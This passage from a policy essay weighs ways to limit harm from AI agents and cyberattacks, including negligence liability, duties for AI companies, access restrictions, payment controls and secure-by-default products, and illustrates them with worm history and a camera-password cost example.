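**Rules for all users** make sense if danger comes from ordinary people's accidents. A government could require anyone who runs an autonomous agent to supervise it, and hold them liable if they don't. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, describes a common test for such liability, under which a person is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The Digest adds that AI systems fail unpredictably and often at scale, which makes the probability and size of the harm hard to estimate.

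Varian found that a negligence rule of this kind works better than strict liability in the weakest-link case, where the system needs both people to be careful. If the person at fault always had to compensate the victim in full, the victim would have no reason to be careful.

General rules are unreliable when many people have to follow them. With a million users, keeping the chance of at least one reckless act below 5% would require each user's probability of acting recklessly to be no more than about one in 20 million. Criminals would also ignore the rules.

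The history of the costliest worms supports limits on capable groups, including prosecutions and sanctions against gangs and states, and stricter duties for organisations that hold powerful exploits or AI systems. Prosecutions and sanctions often fail because governments protect their own hackers. Stricter duties are more practical, since AI companies have offices, assets and something to lose. Kapoor and Narayanan want these companies to be liable for what their agents do.

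Keeping powerful AI in a few hands is more controversial. Amodei favours safeguards that block help with biological weapons. In some of Anthropic's models, these safeguards account for close to 5% of the running cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that restrictions on who can have powerful AI are unenforceable and would leave everyone dependent on a few models.

The best policy may depend on which attackers one expects. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that if the only bad actors are a few sophisticated ones, people can share easily discovered information widely, because those actors probably have it already, but if there are many unsophisticated ones, sharing even easily discovered information is risky. The same reasoning, applied to attack tools, suggests that releasing ARTEX mattered less to a state's best hackers than to people who couldn't have written it.

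Payment controls work because a thief with a password doesn't yet have any money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so the thief needs a money mule to send the funds on in a form that can't be reversed, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. An AI agent may make stealing passwords much cheaper without making mules any easier to recruit. Blocking the banks that served spammers worked for the same reason. But payment controls don't stop accidents, spies or people who want destruction, and extortionists can avoid them by demanding cryptocurrency.

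Safer defaults make sense when careful attackers depend on careless owners. In the total-effort case, Varian concludes that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. For home devices, that is usually the manufacturer. Suppose an insecure camera causes an expected $2 of harm a year to other people. Under the usual test, the owner isn't negligent if securing it would take an hour that they value at $20. But the manufacturer is negligent if it could have given each camera its own password for 20 cents.

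Defaults protect people who never read a warning, and they don't require anyone to identify the least careful user. The firewall that Microsoft turned on by default in 2004 did more against worms than years of advice. Requiring passwords on AI servers would similarly deprive attackers of much free computing power. However, better defaults don't protect old devices that nobody updates, and they can't stop an attacker who has an unknown exploit.

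Relying on one supplier's defaults also has a drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Windows worms of the 2000s as a classic example of what happens when software that many people run has a flaw. But the same uniformity let Microsoft protect a large share of the world's computers with a single update.
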